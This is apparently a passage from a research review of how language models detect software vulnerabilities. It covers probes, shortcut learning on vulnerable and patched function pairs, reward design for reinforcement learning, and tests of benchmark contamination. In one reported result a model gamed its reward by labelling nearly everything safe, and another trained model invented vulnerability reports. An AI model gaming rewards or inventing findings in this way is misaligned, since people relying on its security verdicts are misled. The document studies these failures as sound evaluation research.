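| Picking the shorter version | about 0.9 | about 0.5 | 0 |

The probe ranked 78% of pairs of similar length correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier given only word frequencies, so the probe must have used something besides length and vocabulary. But it was close to chance when the patch removed code.

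This suggests that the probe had mostly learned to recognise the kinds of code that patches add, such as the length check in `save_name`. Such a probe would not help when a patch only deletes code. For example, if a program releases the same block of memory twice, the patch might just remove the second `free(buf);`. The probe would also mistake the faulty length check from the start of this report, `if (len > 640) return;`, for a working one.

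The probe may therefore rely on a shortcut of its own. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the patch removed code in only one pair in eight, which may have left a probe too few examples to learn from. Cichoń and Dmitruk also note that they did not train a probe only on pairs of similar length. They did not train one on a network with random weights either, which would show how much of the result comes from the text alone. Nor did they alter the activations to see whether the verdict would change, so nobody knows whether the models use this information.

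*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) used a probe to classify each function separately. The prompt added information about the surrounding program, such as the function's callers and the kinds of input an attacker might control. On PrimeVul's test pairs, probes on three open models reached 59% to 60% accuracy, 7 to 9 points higher than the same models scored when asked directly. The probes labeled both functions correctly in 20% to 22% of pairs and swapped the labels in only 2% to 3%.

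Lbath and Amini take the low rate of reversals as a sign that the probe captures the vulnerability itself and not features that both versions share. The low rate does rule out reliance on shared features alone, but a probe that detected added checks would also produce it, and they report no test on pairs of similar length. In their validation tests, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points when the prompt contained just the function, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. So on these pairs, most of the information the probe used was in the function's own text.

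### Why a careful reader could also fail

In their audit, Risse and colleagues found that a function's text alone is rarely enough to determine whether it is vulnerable. A careful reader would have to estimate a probability, which might be 80% for a long, risky-looking function and 65% after the patch. If required to answer yes or no, the reader would flag both versions and get the pair wrong, even after noticing the patch and understanding what it does.

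If models were failing in this way, their probabilities should still rank the two versions correctly. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested this on the same six open models by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word after a question about the function. The probabilities ranked 45% to 55% of the pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. The forced choice therefore doesn't explain why these small models fail, at least when they answer without reasoning first. The experiment did not include the larger models, and nobody measured how well human experts do on these pairs.

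Sometimes even a perfect reader couldn't tell from a function's code alone that it is vulnerable. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, CVE-2024-41010. The vulnerable function set a marker to "true" to record that a data structure was in use. Several parts of the kernel could use the structure at once, and a true-or-false marker can't count them, so the kernel could free the memory while one of them still needed it. The fix changed the marker to a number in one file and made the function increase it by one. Setting a marker to "true" is normal code, so a reader who sees only this function has no reason to suspect a flaw.

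Zibaeirad and Vieira collected 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched kernel code and kept the related functions and definitions with each pair. The best detection score among eight models and 15 fine-tuned versions was still only 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most models were strongly biased towards one answer. At the extremes, one model's accuracy was 95 percentage points higher on vulnerable code than on patched code, and another's was 86 points lower. Missing context was therefore not the only obstacle for these models, which were mostly small and were not told to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 did better in the study by Li, Xu and colleagues, but with context the researchers had chosen for it.

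Wrong labels lower the best possible score less on PrimeVul than on VulnPatchPairs. PrimeVul's own manual checks found so few of them that a perfect detector could still get well over 80% of the pairs right if the pairs had no other flaws.

But those checks did not cover a weakness in the patched version's label. A patch removes one flaw, but the function may still have others. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, found a function from the programming language mruby that appears twice in PrimeVul's paired test set with identical text. It is labeled "safe" as the repaired version for one vulnerability and "vulnerable" as the unrepaired version for another. No detector that reads only the function can match both labels. They found ten cases in the test set where similar code had opposite labels for different vulnerabilities.

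They also built a detector that got 64.4% of PrimeVul's pairs right, far above any other published result. That score isn't comparable with the others, because the detector first writes a rule for each pair from the vulnerable version, the patched version, the official description of the flaw and the commit message, then checks each version against that rule. Wang and Huang examined 97 patched functions that the detector had flagged, which count as mistakes, and judged that 17 of them raised genuine security concerns.

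### An agent that names the flaw

The best comparable result comes from a two-agent system that could search the whole program. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 pairs from PrimeVul's test set. The first agent looked for statements that an attacker might exploit. The second traced the data reaching each statement and confirmed the flaw, ruled it out or marked it as uncertain. A function counted as vulnerable if the second agent confirmed at least one flaw. Neither agent saw the patch or the official description.

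With Claude Opus 5.5 at a high reasoning setting, the system got 42% of the pairs right and reversed 2.5%, for a net score of about 0.40. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, Claude Opus 4.8 had a net score of 0.05 on isolated PrimeVul functions. The two studies used different models, instructions and samples, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from access to the program. Pinzger and colleagues also replaced four pairs whose flaw was visible only in other functions.

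Opus 5.5 still flagged 108 of the 200 patched functions. Pinzger and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 compare Opus 5.5's explanations with a description of the real flaw that two of the researchers had verified. They then rescored the pairs, counting a pair as correct if Opus 5.5 explained the real flaw in the vulnerable version and did not report that same flaw in the patched one. Opus 5.5 got 75.5% of the pairs right on this measure.

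The published scores imply that Opus 5.5 explained the real flaw in about 167 of the 200 vulnerable functions, but named that flaw in only about 18 of the patched ones. So it usually noticed that the flaw was gone. It flagged about 90 other patched functions for something else. An agent that listed generic worries at random would also rarely name the repaired flaw, but it would miss the real flaw in most of the vulnerable functions.

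Most of these vulnerabilities became public in 2021 or 2022, before the model's knowledge cutoff, so recalling them could have helped it. Pinzger and colleagues did not check whether the patched functions had other flaws, so it is unclear how many of the 90 objections were valid. Their stricter scores count all 90 as false alarms.

This may also explain why so many models give the same answer for both versions. A model can label a function "vulnerable" because of any flaw it detects, real or not, and the patch leaves most of the code unchanged. A model can therefore understand a repair completely and still flag both versions because of an unrelated line. We can't distinguish this from a failure to notice the repair by looking at the verdicts alone.

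## Experiments that change the fine-tuning data

The experiments so far mostly test finished detectors, so the experimenter has to guess which features a model picked up in training. Experimenters can instead prepare two versions of the training data, with a particular surface correlation useful in only one of them. If the trained models behave differently, the correlation is a likely cause. Risse and Böhme did this when they trained on edited functions and on vulnerable-patched pairs, and other teams have since applied the idea to larger models.

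### The same vulnerable functions, different harmless ones

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, built two datasets that differ only in their harmless functions. Both contain the same 24,747 vulnerable functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes. The unrelated dataset adds 19,418 harmless functions chosen at random, and the paired dataset adds 19,418 patched versions of the vulnerable functions. For example, `save_name` might appear alongside a function that formats a date in the unrelated dataset, but alongside its own patched version in the paired one. Surface features such as length can therefore help a model tell vulnerable functions from harmless ones in the unrelated dataset, but hardly at all in the paired one.

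The team fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 90% of each dataset and tested every version on the remaining 10% of both. They call the whole procedure TrapEval. These are the results for Qwen3-8B when it learned to give only a verdict:

| Harmless functions in training | Harmless functions in test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
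| Unrelated | Unrelated | 84% | 23% | 84% |
| Unrelated | Patched | 97% | 94% | 73% |
| Patched | Patched | 72% | 62% | 66% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 77% | 75% | 66% |

After training on unrelated functions, Qwen3-8B appears to detect vulnerabilities fairly well in other functions of the same kind. But on the paired test set, it flags 94% of patched functions, almost the same share as of vulnerable ones. Its F1 of 73% doesn't reflect most of this failure. The published precision and recall imply that about 57% of the functions in the paired set are vulnerable, so a program that flagged every function would get the same F1.

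Part of the 94% may come from how the team divided the data. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B found 27% of the vulnerable functions in the unrelated test set and 28% in the paired one, so the two are about equally hard. After training on unrelated functions, it found 84% in the unrelated set and 97% in the paired one. The most likely explanation for this gap is that the team split the two datasets separately, which would put most of the paired test set's vulnerable functions into the unrelated dataset's training data. The model would then have learned to call those functions vulnerable, and their patched versions are nearly identical.

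But overlap probably isn't the whole explanation. A version of Qwen3-8B trained to write out its reasoning found 61% of the vulnerable functions in one test set and 63% in the other, so it seems to have gained little from any overlap. It still flagged 27% of unrelated functions and 60% of patched ones.

Training on patched functions helped a little. Qwen3-8B then flagged vulnerable functions 10 percentage points more often than patched ones. (For complete pairs, this gap equals the net score from the previous section.) But it flagged vulnerable functions only 2 points more often than unrelated ones, so what it learned from patches barely helped it tell ordinary functions apart. Risse and Böhme found much the same with smaller models.

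Training on pairs of vulnerable and patched functions can also teach new shortcuts. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which trained a detector to write out its reasoning, tried using patched functions as the only harmless examples. It reports that this made shortcuts easy to learn, because in most datasets the patched code differs from the vulnerable code by only a few lines, often one added check. It then went back to including ordinary harmless code.

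### Whether written reasoning helped

For the reasoning versions, a stronger model such as GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation for every function, and the five models learned to produce an explanation before the verdict. Qwen3-8B's results were:

| Harmless functions in training | Harmless functions in test | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 61% | 27% | 67% |
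| Unrelated | Patched | 63% | 60% | 61% |
| Patched | Patched | 49% | 43% | 54% |
| Patched | Unrelated | 50% | 48% | 54% |

Reasoning mostly made the models flag fewer functions, whether vulnerable or patched. Huang and colleagues say that it significantly mitigates false alarms on patched code, which fell from 94% to 60%, but the share of vulnerable functions flagged fell by about as much, from 97% to 63%. The gap between the two rates was 3 points without reasoning and 4 with it. Across all five models, the gap was 2 to 3 points without reasoning and 3 to 6 with it.

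The team also applied seven meaning-preserving edits to the test functions, including renaming, dead code and extra spacing. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 percentage points for models trained without reasoning, and in most cases by no more than 1.1 for those trained with it. This suggests that the reasoning models depend less on wording. However, they started from lower scores, and edits can't lower accuracy much when a detector's answers on pairs are already close to guesses.

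The team also tested whether models do better when a patch changes more of the code. They measured the similarity of each pair with CodeBLEU, a score that compares wording, syntax and data flow. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 54% on the most similar pairs and 64% on the least similar. For individual functions, the correlation was very weak, between −0.03 and −0.07 for the five models, though statistically significant for all of them. Correlations this small hardly support the team's phrase "gap-dictated decisions". The researchers also point out that a larger change is easier for anyone to notice, including a human expert.

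With reasoning, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Huang and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the models had stopped using the shortcut. Their reasoning models missed more vulnerabilities, which pushed F1 towards 50% for patches of every size, and scores in such a narrow range can't vary much with anything. The correlation may have disappeared because the models were doing little better than guessing. Qwen3-8B's accuracy with reasoning, for example, was between 52% and 56% in every group.

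### How the reasoning failed

To see what went wrong, the team gave another language model, Qwen3.5-plus, each wrong answer together with the code and the reference explanation. It summarised the mistakes, sorted a sample of 3,000 summaries into eight types, and then assigned every failure to one type:

| Type of failure | Typical mistake |
|---|---|
| Control flow | Misjudges which lines can run, or in what order |
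| Library behaviour | Assumes that a safe library function is unsafe, or gets its return value wrong |
| Missing context | Ignores checks made by callers or other parts of the program |
| Types and arithmetic | Misunderstands overflow, signed numbers or memory layout |
| Wrong category | Confuses an ordinary bug with a vulnerability, or one kind of vulnerability with another |
| Concurrency and lifetimes | Misses a use of freed memory, or imagines a conflict that a lock prevents |
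| Trust in inputs | Treats internal data as hostile, or hostile data as safe |
| Invented code | Refers to variables or calls that are not there |

False alarms came disproportionately from mistakes about control flow and library behaviour. When Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on unrelated functions and tested on patched ones, these two types of mistake made up 50% of false alarms but 11% of missed vulnerabilities. Misses came more often from wrong categories and from mistakes about concurrency and lifetimes, which together accounted for 62% of misses in one test of DeepSeek-Coder. Wrong category was the most common type of mistake overall.

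These proportions depend heavily on the reference explanations. The model that wrote them was given the label and had to justify it. If the label was wrong, the explanation supported a wrong answer, and Qwen3.5-plus could then count a sound objection as a reasoning failure. The "missing context" type is also a little unfair to models that were given only one function. Huang and colleagues describe the results as patterns in one evaluator's descriptions, not as a direct measurement of how the models reason.

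They also expect larger models to have the same underlying problem, but they didn't test any. They didn't test other ways of teaching a model to reason either, and these turn out to matter a great deal.

### Blocking the use of names

If a model relies on a known shortcut, an experimenter can try to train the model not to use it. Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, tried this with the names of variables and library functions. Their method, CausalVul, builds on small models such as CodeBERT and UniXcoder.

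They first showed that the models used these names. They renamed variables in vulnerable test functions to names common in harmless training code, and gave harmless functions names common in vulnerable code. On BigVul, this cut CodeBERT's F1 from 0.36 to 0.21, whereas random names cut it only to 0.32. Adding dead code made of library calls typical of the opposite label cut F1 to 0.10, about the score for flagging every function as vulnerable. Other dead code left F1 at 0.35, so the added length was not the cause. The random renaming used in most robustness tests can therefore greatly understate how much a model depends on names.

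To remove this dependence, Rahman and colleagues borrowed a formula from the statistics of causation:

P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *x*, *m*) · P(*m*)

Here *Y* is the label, *x* is the code and *m* is a set of names. The left side is the probability of a vulnerability if someone wrote exactly this code, regardless of the habits that usually go with such code. The right side estimates that probability by averaging the prediction over many sets of names.

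The classifier gets two inputs. The first is the language model's summary of the function it must judge. The second is the output of the network's early layers, which mostly capture wording, for a different function. During training, this companion function has the same label as the function being judged and shares names with it, so the classifier can learn the link between names and labels from the companion. To judge a new function, the classifier averages 40 predictions, each made with a random companion. If names typical of vulnerable code raise some predictions and other names lower others, these effects should roughly cancel.

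However, the main input still contains the function's own names. The method works only if the model learns during training to get that information from the companion instead, and the researchers say they are not sure that the main input contains the real causes of vulnerabilities.

F1 rose by up to 5 percentage points on the ordinary Devign test set and up to 3 on the ordinary BigVul test set. The gains were sometimes larger on functions edited to mislead the model. With the misleading library calls, UniXcoder's F1 on Devign rose from 0.35 to 0.57, close to its original 0.63, but on BigVul it rose only from 0.09 to 0.14.

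These robustness tests used the same two cues that CausalVul was built to block. Only the change of dataset could test other cues. UniXcoder trained on BigVul and tested on Devign improved from 0.07 to as much as 0.21, which the paper reports as a gain of 200%, but flagging every function in Devign would score about 0.63. In the other direction, no version scored above 0.13, and flagging every function would score about 0.11. The team ran no test on vulnerable-patched pairs. CausalVul made some models less dependent on names, but there is little sign that they learned to find flaws instead.

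### Adding examples with the opposite label

Another remedy works even if nobody knows the shortcut in advance. For every training function, the experimenter adds a copy with a small change that reverses the label. Any feature the two versions share then appears equally often with "vulnerable" and "harmless", so it can't help the detector.

Egea, Halder and Dutta (2025), in *VISION*, tested this on improper input validation, a broad type of flaw in which a program fails to check data it receives. They took 13,778 examples for this flaw type from PrimeVul, only 429 of them vulnerable, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each one to reverse its label. Their detector was a network that reads a graph of the code, but the remedy could apply to language models too.

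When trained only on original functions, the detector got 4.5% of test pairs right and labeled both versions safe in nearly all the others. When trained on equal numbers of originals and rewrites, it got 95.8% of pairs right, far more than any other detector in this report.

The test pairs came from the same process, though, which created a shortcut. Because 13,349 of the originals were harmless, GPT-4o-mini wrote 97% of the vulnerable functions and only 3% of the harmless ones. A detector that flagged every function GPT-4o-mini wrote, without looking for flaws, would get about 97% of the pairs right and reverse the other 3%. The best version of VISION got 95.8% right and reversed 3.8%.

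The match doesn't prove that VISION learned this rule. A version trained on 60% originals got 93.7% of pairs right and reversed none, which the rule can't produce. But GPT-4o-mini's rewrites do contain giveaways. In one published example, the model made a harmless function vulnerable by adding a parameter called `user_input`. The natural check would be to test the detector on PrimeVul's real pairs, where programmers wrote both versions, but Egea and colleagues report no such test. Their results show that the detector can separate originals from rewrites, but not whether it learned anything about input validation.

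### Rewarding a correct explanation

Fine-tuning on written explanations teaches a model to imitate them. With reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. In the common method GRPO, it might write eight answers about the same function, each of which gets a reward *r*. The training signal for answer *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of *r*) / standard deviation of *r*.

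If two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the other six are wrong and earn −1, the mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. The right answers get a signal of 1.73 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that function.

The shortcuts a model learns in reinforcement learning depend on what is rewarded. *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on pairs of vulnerable and patched code, with the surrounding code included. Rewarding only a correct verdict left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. When the model was rewarded for naming the right type of weakness, it learned to call nearly everything safe, because that was an easier way to earn rewards. *VulnLLM-R* also lists reinforcement learning with an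 outcome-only reward among its failed attempts.

Verdicts make a poor reward because a model can label a function correctly without identifying its flaw. Before this training, Qwen3-4B correctly labelled 138 of 400 vulnerable functions, but the published percentages imply that it identified the actual flaw in only about 15 of them. Rewarding the verdict would have reinforced the other 123 or so answers too.

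The team therefore had another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compare each explanation with the official description and the patch. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, used a similar reward:

*R* = 0.4 × outcome + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning

The outcome score is 1 if the model identifies the real flaw, or correctly reports that the patch has removed it, and −1 otherwise. The location and reasoning scores range from 0 to 1 and count only when the outcome score is 1. VULPO also increases the training signal for vulnerable functions and hard examples, so that labelling everything safe earns less reward.

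Both papers score about 985 test pairs by the flaw the model names rather than by its verdict, as Pinzger and colleagues did for Opus 5.5. The model therefore isn't penalized for reporting other flaws in a patched function.

| Model | Pairs correct | Pairs reversed | Real flaw named in vulnerable version | Same flaw named in patched version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for the task | 7.5% | 3.8% | 8.6% | 4.9% |
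| Fine-tuned on explanations | 15.0% | 3.0% | 17.3% | 5.4% |
| Trained with a reward for the verdict (MARCO) | 11.5% | 1.6% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| Trained with a reward for reasoning (OpenVul) | 21.1% | 5.1% | 26.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with a reward for reasoning (VULPO) | 22.6% | 6.2% | 28.0% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | 22.5% | 2.0% | 26.1% | 5.5% |

The last two columns are sums of the published pair outcomes. The reward for reasoning did more to help the model find flaws than to help it notice repairs. VULPO found 11 percentage points more of the real flaws than fine-tuning alone, but it also reported already repaired flaws about twice as often. Its net score rose from 12 to 16 points. DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, found nearly as many flaws as VULPO and reported half as many already repaired flaws.

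This is still better evidence of reasoning than a rise in F1. A detector that flagged functions for being long would score nothing here, because it would have to name the flaw. The same judge model gave the rewards and graded the test, which could have favoured VULPO, but an independent judge put its score at 22.3%. However, the model missed the real flaw in 72% of vulnerable functions.

Li, Yu and Wang also found a problem relevant to TrapEval. They compared two ways of obtaining explanations for fine-tuning. In one, the teacher model was given the answer and explained it. In the other, it analysed the code without the answer, and a judge kept only the correct analyses. The model trained on the second kind of explanation got three times as many pairs right. Models trained on the first kind had learned to write as if they had been given the answer, and they invented vulnerability reports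 and weakness types unrelated to the code.

The explanations in TrapEval came from a teacher that had been given the answer, so its weak results with reasoning may reflect how the explanations were produced more than any limit on what models of this size can learn. The same problem may affect *R2Vul* (2025), which trains a model to prefer valid explanations over flawed ones. In Li, Yu and Wang's test, its 7-billion-parameter version got only 3.8% of the pairs right and reversed the labels on 9.6%. But R2Vul's training prompts showed single functions, so the test's added context may also have lowered its score.

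Broader security training seems to help somewhat. *MiST* (2026) gives Qwen3 models extra training on cybersecurity material before fine-tuning them on PrimeVul. The 32-billion-parameter version got 21.3% of PrimeVul's pairs right, compared with 18.2% without the extra training. Both figures count only verdicts and are below the 25% that random flagging can reach.

To test the models on functions they could not have seen, the VULPO team collected 31 pairs from fixes newer than every tested model's knowledge cutoff. VULPO again scored higher than several much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but with so few pairs, each one changes a model's score by about three percentage points. Neither this team nor Li, Yu and Wang tested their detectors on edited code, so nobody knows whether training on explanations made these models less sensitive to names and layout.

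## Tests of whether a model has already seen the answers

Most of the flaws in these benchmarks became public before the knowledge cutoffs of current models, so a model may score well because it remembers something about them. How much this helps depends on what it remembers.

### Three things a model may have seen

If `save_name` comes from a well-known open-source program, a model's training data could have included the program's code, a public report of the overflow, or a copy of the benchmark with its labels.

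| In the training data | What the model could remember | What this would inflate |
|---|---|---|
| The code | Whether the callers limit `len` | Scores on functions that need missing context |
| The public report or fix commit | That `save_name` had a buffer overflow, and perhaps how a developer repaired it | Recall and F1, scores for naming the flaw, and pair-correct if the model remembers the repair |
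| The benchmark's labels | That the dataset calls this text vulnerable | Every score based on verdicts, even where the label is wrong |

A model can remember code without knowing whether it is vulnerable. Familiarity with the code gives it the same advantage as an engineer who knows a project well, so this is hardly cheating, but the model would lose that advantage on a company's private code.

Public reports mostly describe vulnerable code, so a model that remembers them will flag more of the vulnerable functions. If it remembers only that `save_name` had a flaw, it will probably flag the patched version too and get the pair wrong. Remembering reports is a particular concern in tests where a model has to name the real flaw, like the one Pinzger and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, because the answer is in the report.

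Only memory of the labels would help a model reproduce a benchmark's arbitrary labelling mistakes. BigVul labels some functions vulnerable only because a commit tidied their spacing. If a general-purpose model that has not been fine-tuned on BigVul flags these functions more often than similar ones labelled safe, its training data may have included the labels.

### Leaking the test set on purpose

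In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a detector has already seen the test labels. They split Devign, DiverseVul and PrimeVul into training, tuning and test sets and fine-tuned CodeT5+, a small model, on each training set. For each dataset, they then trained five more versions with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test set added to the training data.

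Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount added. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a detector has equal precision and recall and an F1 of *F*₀ without leakage. If it remembers the label of every leaked function and does no better on the others, leaking a share *s* of the test set gives

*F* = *F*₀ + *s*(1 − *F*₀).

With *F*₀ = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2, F1 rises by 0.10 to 0.60. A detector with a lower starting score has more room to improve, so the same gain would mean that it had memorized only some of the leaked functions.

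The experiment shows how much leaked labels can inflate the scores of a small fine-tuned classifier, which trained on each leaked function and its label ten times. A large general-purpose model might have seen the same function once, without a label, among trillions of other tokens. The 0.08 to 0.11 difference is therefore not an estimate of how much leakage inflates the scores of models like GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8.

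Evertz and colleagues also reviewed all 72 papers on language models and security that appeared at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They judged that leakage affected or probably affected 47 of them, or 65%, although another passage in their paper gives 57%. Only ten of the 47 papers discussed the problem. For 27 of the 47, the reviewers had no direct evidence and inferred leakage from circumstances, such as a test set that was public before the model's training cutoff. The 65% therefore mostly measures how often researchers failed to rule leakage out. It also covers security research in general, and only 15 of the 72 papers were about detecting vulnerabilities.

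### Asking models to recite PrimeVul

Evertz and colleagues looked for leakage by testing whether seven general-purpose models could reproduce parts of PrimeVul from memory. Four were commercial or accessed through their makers' services: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The other three were open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

The team sampled 100 commits and asked each model to reconstruct the full commit message from its first half, the project's name and the commit's ID. In a second test, also with 100 samples, each model had to complete a function from its first half. An answer counted as a match if the number of words found in both the answer and the original was at least 75% of the number found in either.

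No model produced a match in either test. Developers often train chat models in ways that may make them less likely to recite text, so the team also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 complete commit messages to undo this. It still reproduced none of the original messages.

Evertz and colleagues then searched for the projects' repositories in the web archives listed in the paper on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and found none of the repositories there. They conclude there is "strong evidence that data leakage is unlikely in this case".

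That conclusion is too strong because the GPT-3 paper came out in 2020, so its list can't include the later archives that newer models may have trained on. Model developers also don't depend on web archives for code. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) points out that code from GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, is prominent in the training data of several well-known models.

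The tests also checked only for close copies of the text. A model could fail to reproduce the wording of a commit message and still have learned that a certain function once had an overflow. Evertz and colleagues did not ask the models for a function's label or for the flaw that its commit repaired. Their result is good evidence that these seven models had not memorised PrimeVul word for word, but much weaker evidence about whether they had memorised the flaws.

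### Guessing the label from a file name

A more direct test for memorised labels is to ask for the label and withhold the code. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, did this for the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of 2,740 small Java programs with planted flaws and harmless lookalikes. In their study, the model had to decide whether a static analyser's alarm was real or false, whereas most of this report covers function-level detection.

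The programs have uninformative names such as `BenchmarkTest00171`. Given only the name, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly guessed whether a program was vulnerable 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%. Since 51.6% of the programs are vulnerable, answering "vulnerable" every time would also be right 51.6% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that the models could not recall a label from its number, but they might still have recognised a program from its code. Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 records of agents working on the benchmark for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found no claims of having seen the answers. This adds little evidence, because a model can use memorised answers without mentioning them.

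An agent with internet access could find the benchmark's published results or the fix commit online without having memorised the answer. Xiong and Zhang therefore turned off web browsing where they could. When they turned it back on for 50 harmless programs, the agent recognised 41 of the false alarms, compared with 43 without browsing, so web access didn't help in this test.

### Cases dated after the cutoff

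The usual way to rule out memorization is to test a model on material newer than its training data. Xiong and Zhang took five C and C++ projects whose developers had fixed vulnerabilities between January and March 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. They ran the static analyser CodeQL on the code from just before each fix and sampled 50 of its 804 alarms. Two experienced programmers judged 28 of the sampled alarms to be real and 22 to be false.

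Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that could search the project, recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real alarm. Its F1 score for identifying false alarms was 95.5%, compared with 61% for dismissing every alarm. Without tools, the same model recognised only eight false alarms, and it did no better when the researchers gave it the files the agent had read.

The labels were new, so the agent could not have memorised them, but Xiong and Zhang go too far in calling the data "contamination-free". They used fixes from 2026 to choose the projects, but the alarms could come from anywhere in the code. Some of that code may have been public for years, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have trained on it.

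The alarms were also a weak test of reasoning about security. At least 12 of the 22 false alarms were unused-variable warnings. The agent could refute such a warning without understanding an attack, by finding where the program uses the variable.

The same model and agent had an F1 of only 70.6% on 50 alarms from older Java projects. The two sets differ in language, kinds of alarm and how the researchers labelled them, so the gap doesn't show that the model worked better on unfamiliar code. A lower score on the newer cases would have been just as hard to interpret.

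### Old and new flaws in one benchmark

Comparing old and new flaws within one benchmark removes some of these differences. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for penetration testing, in which security experts attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The benchmark's 346 tasks, set in 12 simulated systems, cover 208 publicly listed vulnerabilities and 83 other weaknesses. For each of nine models, the paper compared tasks based on vulnerabilities disclosed before the model's cutoff with all the other tasks.

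The table gives averages over the nine models, calculated from the published scores, which run from 0 to 1.

| Task | Disclosed before cutoff | All others | Models that did better on the older flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | 0.37 | 0.17 | 9 of 9 |
| Discarding those that don't apply | 0.58 | 0.49 | 7 of 9 |
| Choosing what to attack next | 0.45 | 0.31 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0 of 9 |
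| Repairing a broken exploit | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1 of 9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models had no consistent advantage on older flaws and that exposure to public reports had little effect. But the advantage disappears over the whole benchmark because large differences in opposite directions cancel out. Every model was better at finding the older weaknesses, as one would expect if it remembered reports of them, but worse at exploiting them, which memory can't easily explain.

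The two groups differ in more than age. The second group includes the 83 weaknesses that have no public listing, such as weak passwords. For Claude 3.7, the group contains 96 weaknesses, so only 13 were publicly listed vulnerabilities newer than its cutoff. A weak password may be hard to find by searching vulnerability databases but easy to exploit. That could produce the pattern in the table even if the models remembered nothing.

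The tasks also limit how much memory could help. The models wrote search queries to find weaknesses, and older vulnerabilities may have more written about them online. They received a description of each weakness they had to exploit, so they had less need to remember it. The comparison therefore can't show whether memory mattered.

### Contamination in general coding benchmarks

The evidence of memorised answers is much stronger for SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported bug in a Python project. Liang and colleagues gave ten models only the project's name and the bug report and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 did best, naming the right file 76% of the time. Its score was still 70% when the researchers excluded reports that mentioned file paths or import statements. It scored 50% on other, mostly newer, reports from the same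 projects and 47% on reports from other popular projects. The 20-point gap within the same projects is a stronger sign of memorisation than the 70% alone, because a model that knows a project's layout can often guess the file.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more persistent test. GPT-5 received each task with its solution and had 15 turns to elicit another model's knowledge of it. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the task's text. Such knowledge also appeared to raise scores. One task's hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes while working on the task.

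OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same test found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, mostly because of faulty tests or instructions, and calls for new benchmarks written by experienced developers.

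These findings make the PrimeVul test less reassuring, though they don't show that models have memorised vulnerability datasets, which are less widely discussed. Evertz and colleagues used fixed prompts, whereas GPT-5 could keep changing its approach towards a known target. Newer models may also have memorised more. When Liang and colleagues gave models the code just before a fix, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed at least one changed passage word for word in 12% of the tasks, and Claude 4 Opus in 32%. Some of these passages may have been short enough to guess, but that would not easily explain the increase.

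### Separating memory from difficulty

A lower score on newer tasks could mean that the model can't rely on memory, or just that the newer tasks are harder. To reduce this ambiguity, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the bug. The class `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The programs behaved the same way and still contained the bug.

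The disguise lowered four models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Disguised code could simply be harder to work with, a problem for most tests that use meaning-preserving edits, so the researchers applied the same disguise to tasks newer than all four models. Success rates on those tasks did not fall, although the agents needed more steps. This suggests that much of the loss on SWE-bench Verified came from removing familiar features.

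The models may have lost familiarity with the projects rather than memory of the answers. The disguise may also hamper an agent more on one set of tasks than on the other. Even so, the design is better than comparing old and new tasks directly, because it compares each task with a disguised version of itself.

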